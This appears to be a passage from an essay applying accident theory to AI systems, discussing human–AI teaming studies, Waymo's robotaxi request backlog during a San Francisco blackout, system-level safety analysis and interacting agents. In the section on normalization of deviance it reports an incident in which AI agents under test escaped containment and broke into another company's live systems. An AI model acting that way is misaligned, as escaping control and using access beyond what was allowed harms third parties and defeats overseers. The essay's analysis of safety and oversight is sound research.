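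People may also need to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the studies in the 2024 analysis and found that most had not told participants whether their answers were right. Explanations from the AI were associated with better joint results in studies that gave this feedback and worse results in studies that didn't. The evidence is tentative, but it fits Bainbridge's concern about practice. Someone who works with an AI that errs once in ten cases can soon learn what its errors look like, but may never see an error if the AI errs once in a million.

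### Robotaxis in a power cut

The experiments mostly pair one person with one AI system. But on 20 December 2025, Waymo's whole fleet of driverless taxis in San Francisco needed help from the same staff. A fire at an electricity substation had cut power to about a third of the city, and the traffic lights there had gone dark.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Sometimes a car sends staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The Voice of San Francisco reports evidence from a Waymo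 product director that the cars coped early on, but that requests mounted as the blackout continued into the evening.

Sensible requests can overload such a service. Suppose 1,000 cars each meet a dark traffic light every five minutes and ask for help at 10% of them. They send 20 requests a minute, but the staff can answer only 15. The queue grows until about 250 cars are stopped in the road. The other 750 then send 15 requests a minute, which the staff can keep up with. If each car asked for help at 7% of dark lights instead, there would be only 14 requests a minute and no lasting queue. An engineer who examined one car would see almost no difference between the two designs.

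The real queue also affected the people trying to clear the streets. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, says Waymo attributed slow answers on its hotline for emergency services to the same surge in requests. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold. This was a common-cause failure, because the event that stopped the cars also slowed the hotline meant for dealing with stuck cars.

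The size of the problem is less clear than its cause. Waymo told a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later used Waymo's data to count nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Some of those cars may have been stuck in ordinary traffic, since the dark traffic lights had already caused gridlock. Almost everything known about the requests comes from Waymo. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, wanted the company to be much more forthcoming.

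Advocates of correct components could say that the cars weren't good enough, since a car that always judged a dark intersection correctly wouldn't need to ask staff. Waymo's main remedy, which follows this reasoning, is to give the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross more decisively. Whether that is safe depends on how often staff corrected the cars when they asked, and Waymo's account doesn't include that figure.

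Outside experts want changes to the rest of the system. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, calls for backup remote staff for catastrophes. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University wants companies to prove they could handle an earthquake. An earthquake might cut both the power to the traffic lights and the connection between the cars and the remote staff. Extra staff would not help then, and the cars would need to get off the road safely by themselves.

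### Accident theory applied to AI

The queue of robotaxis fits the older theories easily, because the requests interacted in a way that no single car's design revealed and a busy street has little slack. Researchers have begun to apply those theories to AI more generally. Kroll and colleagues argue that the AI industry treats safety as a property of the model. Developers train it to behave well, test it on benchmarks and add filters that block bad outputs. These steps improve a component, and Kroll and colleagues accept that they are necessary, but deny that they can establish the safety of a hospital or a bank that uses the model.

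The principle is sound, but some of the paper's examples are weak. It presents Chernobyl as a disaster in which investigators found no specific component failure and no departure from procedure, but Perrow excluded Chernobyl from his normal accidents because designers, managers and workers had all made large mistakes. Another example is a security update that stopped a large fraction of the world's computers. The paper describes the update as improperly formatted, so a faulty part started the failure, although it was so large because so many organisations depended on one product.

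Kroll and colleagues are more persuasive about human oversight. A company can describe its system as supervised without making supervision possible. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of medicines, the hospital may blame the nurse whose job was to check it, even if the nurse lacked the time or information to do so. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking her bicycle across a road in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the pedestrian. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

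*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI laboratories with the organisations behind Three Mile Island, the Challenger launch and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Barkett and colleagues argue that in each case, people under pressure to produce came to accept warning signs as normal because nothing terrible had happened yet. The paper also cites OpenAI's report on an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents undergoing tests escaped their containment and broke into another company's live systems. The outcome therefore depended on the test environment and the other company's defences as well as on the model. The comparison starts from disasters, a weakness Perrow complained about. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how such drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

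*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis, to AI. The paper applies it to three systems: a simple statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses without a person's approval, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. The basic steps worked for all three, but the analysts had to adjust them for models whose reasoning people can't inspect and whose outputs vary widely. They also had to define losses more broadly, because artists and technology companies may disagree about whether an image generator has harmed anyone, while everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss.

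The medical trial shows what the method can add. A chatbot that gives medical advice is a controller, and its process model of the patient contains only what the patient has typed. An analyst who asked how that model could be wrong would soon consider a patient who leaves out a symptom, and could then require the chatbot to ask about warning signs before it recommends staying at home. Testing it on exam questions would not reveal the need for this rule, because the questions supply all the symptoms. However, three case studies by the people who adapted the method can show only that it is usable. A comparison like the Stuttgart experiment, preferably with experienced analysts, would be needed to show that it finds more hazards than the alternatives.

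An industrial example shows how hard such effects are to quantify. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, consider an AI system that watches for leaks while a ship takes on liquid hydrogen as fuel. It predicts whether the gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. A standard risk calculation supports adding a monitor for the AI and a check on its inputs, because both reduce missed leaks. But the calculation leaves out whether the operators understand the warnings and trust them to the right degree.

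Flehmig and colleagues propose multiplying the risk by a number between 0 and 2 that reflects how well the AI, the operators and the organisation fit together. This makes the omission visible, but they give no data linking a score to an accident rate, and the upper limit of 2 looks arbitrary. In the earlier example of two backup channels, a modest shared cause made a joint failure 500 times as likely. The emergency shutdown in their system matters more than the score, because it still operates if the AI misses a leak or the operators do nothing. Two hundred seconds is little time to work out what is happening, so the operators would need a well-practised response.

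### Agents without a common designer

One organisation can decide how the parts of the hydrogen system fit together. That may not be possible for AI agents, which carry out tasks for different owners with little supervision.

Suppose two shops sell the same book, and each has an agent that sets its price. One shop wants to be slightly cheaper, so its agent charges 99% of the other's price. The other shop has a better reputation, so its agent charges 105% of its rival's price. Although both agents follow their specifications exactly, every round of changes multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04. A £20 book costs about £40 after 18 rounds and more than £900 after 100, which takes less than two hours if each round takes a minute.

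An engineer who saw both rules could find the problem by multiplying two numbers, but the shops are competitors and neither would show the other its rule. Assume-guarantee contracts have the same limitation, because someone has to see both sides to compare them. Rismani and colleagues, following the STPA handbook, define hazards within a boundary where the designers have some control, and no such boundary contains both agents here. Each shop can still protect itself by setting a maximum price, which works whatever the other agent does. Local limits like this will probably matter more as agents from different owners interact more often.

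Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, says that people can't trace harms of this kind to a single agent, and recommends mapping which agents interact. The map would grow quickly, because 100 agents form 4,950 pairs, and it would need constant revision if agents can choose whom to interact with.

Agents may also fail together because they share a model or a similar design. Many companies build their products on the same few large models, and Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) call this a source of correlated failures in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. A small defect in one model can appear in every product that relies on it, and an attack that works on one product may work on others with a similar design. When a company uses one AI model to check another, both may fail on the same cases. Similarly, voting helped less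 in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment when one model had written all the programs.

Kolt and colleagues also expect failures to spread from AI systems into the networks around them, as a power cut can disable the internet connections that help keep the power on. Their argument relies largely on analogies with power grids, markets and epidemics, so it doesn't show how likely such a cascade is. They think AI systems with few connections to anything else pose less severe risks, which fits Perrow's advice to loosen the coupling.

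### Could AI find the interactions that people miss?

Perrow's pessimism depends on a limit of human understanding that an AI model doesn't obviously share. A model could read every manual, drawing and incident report for a plant, compare each pair of specifications, and repeat the work after every change. In several of the accidents described in earlier sections, somebody had already written down the relevant information. Babcock & Wilcox had a memo about operators who cut off coolant injection too early, and the team that built the Mars Polar Lander had a test report about false signals from its legs. An AI model might have brought those documents to the people who needed them.

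AI could also make formal methods more useful. A model could propose thousands of safety constraints and a model checker could search the design for ways to violate them, so nobody would need to trust the AI's reasoning about the violations. Dalrymple and colleagues divide the work similarly in guaranteed safe AI. Kolt and colleagues write that human oversight may be too slow for AI systems that operate at large scale, and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its faults.

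However, an AI can't read what nobody has recorded. The Navy had this problem with its ZOG computer system on the aircraft carrier. Documents can also be wrong. A reassuring description of the Mars lander's software misled the experts who reviewed the landing, and might well have misled an AI too.

Someone also has to act on what the AI finds. Suppose it lists 500 possible interactions in a plant, ten of which are real hazards that the engineers had missed. If an engineer needs two hours to examine each interaction, the whole list takes 1,000 hours, or 100 hours for each real hazard. That is worth the time if one of the hazards could destroy the plant, but a team as overworked as the lander's would be tempted to skim the list. The participants in the medical trial had only two or three suggestions to choose from and still chose poorly, though engineers should do better in their own field.

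AI systems have now shown skill at writing proofs, but this is not direct evidence that they can find hazards, because a prover is given the statement to prove. A fair test would give an AI and a team of experienced analysts the same documents for a real system, then compare the hazards each listed with those that later came to light. The test should use a system whose problems became public only after the AI's training ended, because any large language model has probably been trained on accounts of Three Mile Island and the Mars Polar Lander, and could name the right valve or the missing line of code from memory. It should also count the false alarms on each list and check how many of the real hazards the system's managers would have believed.
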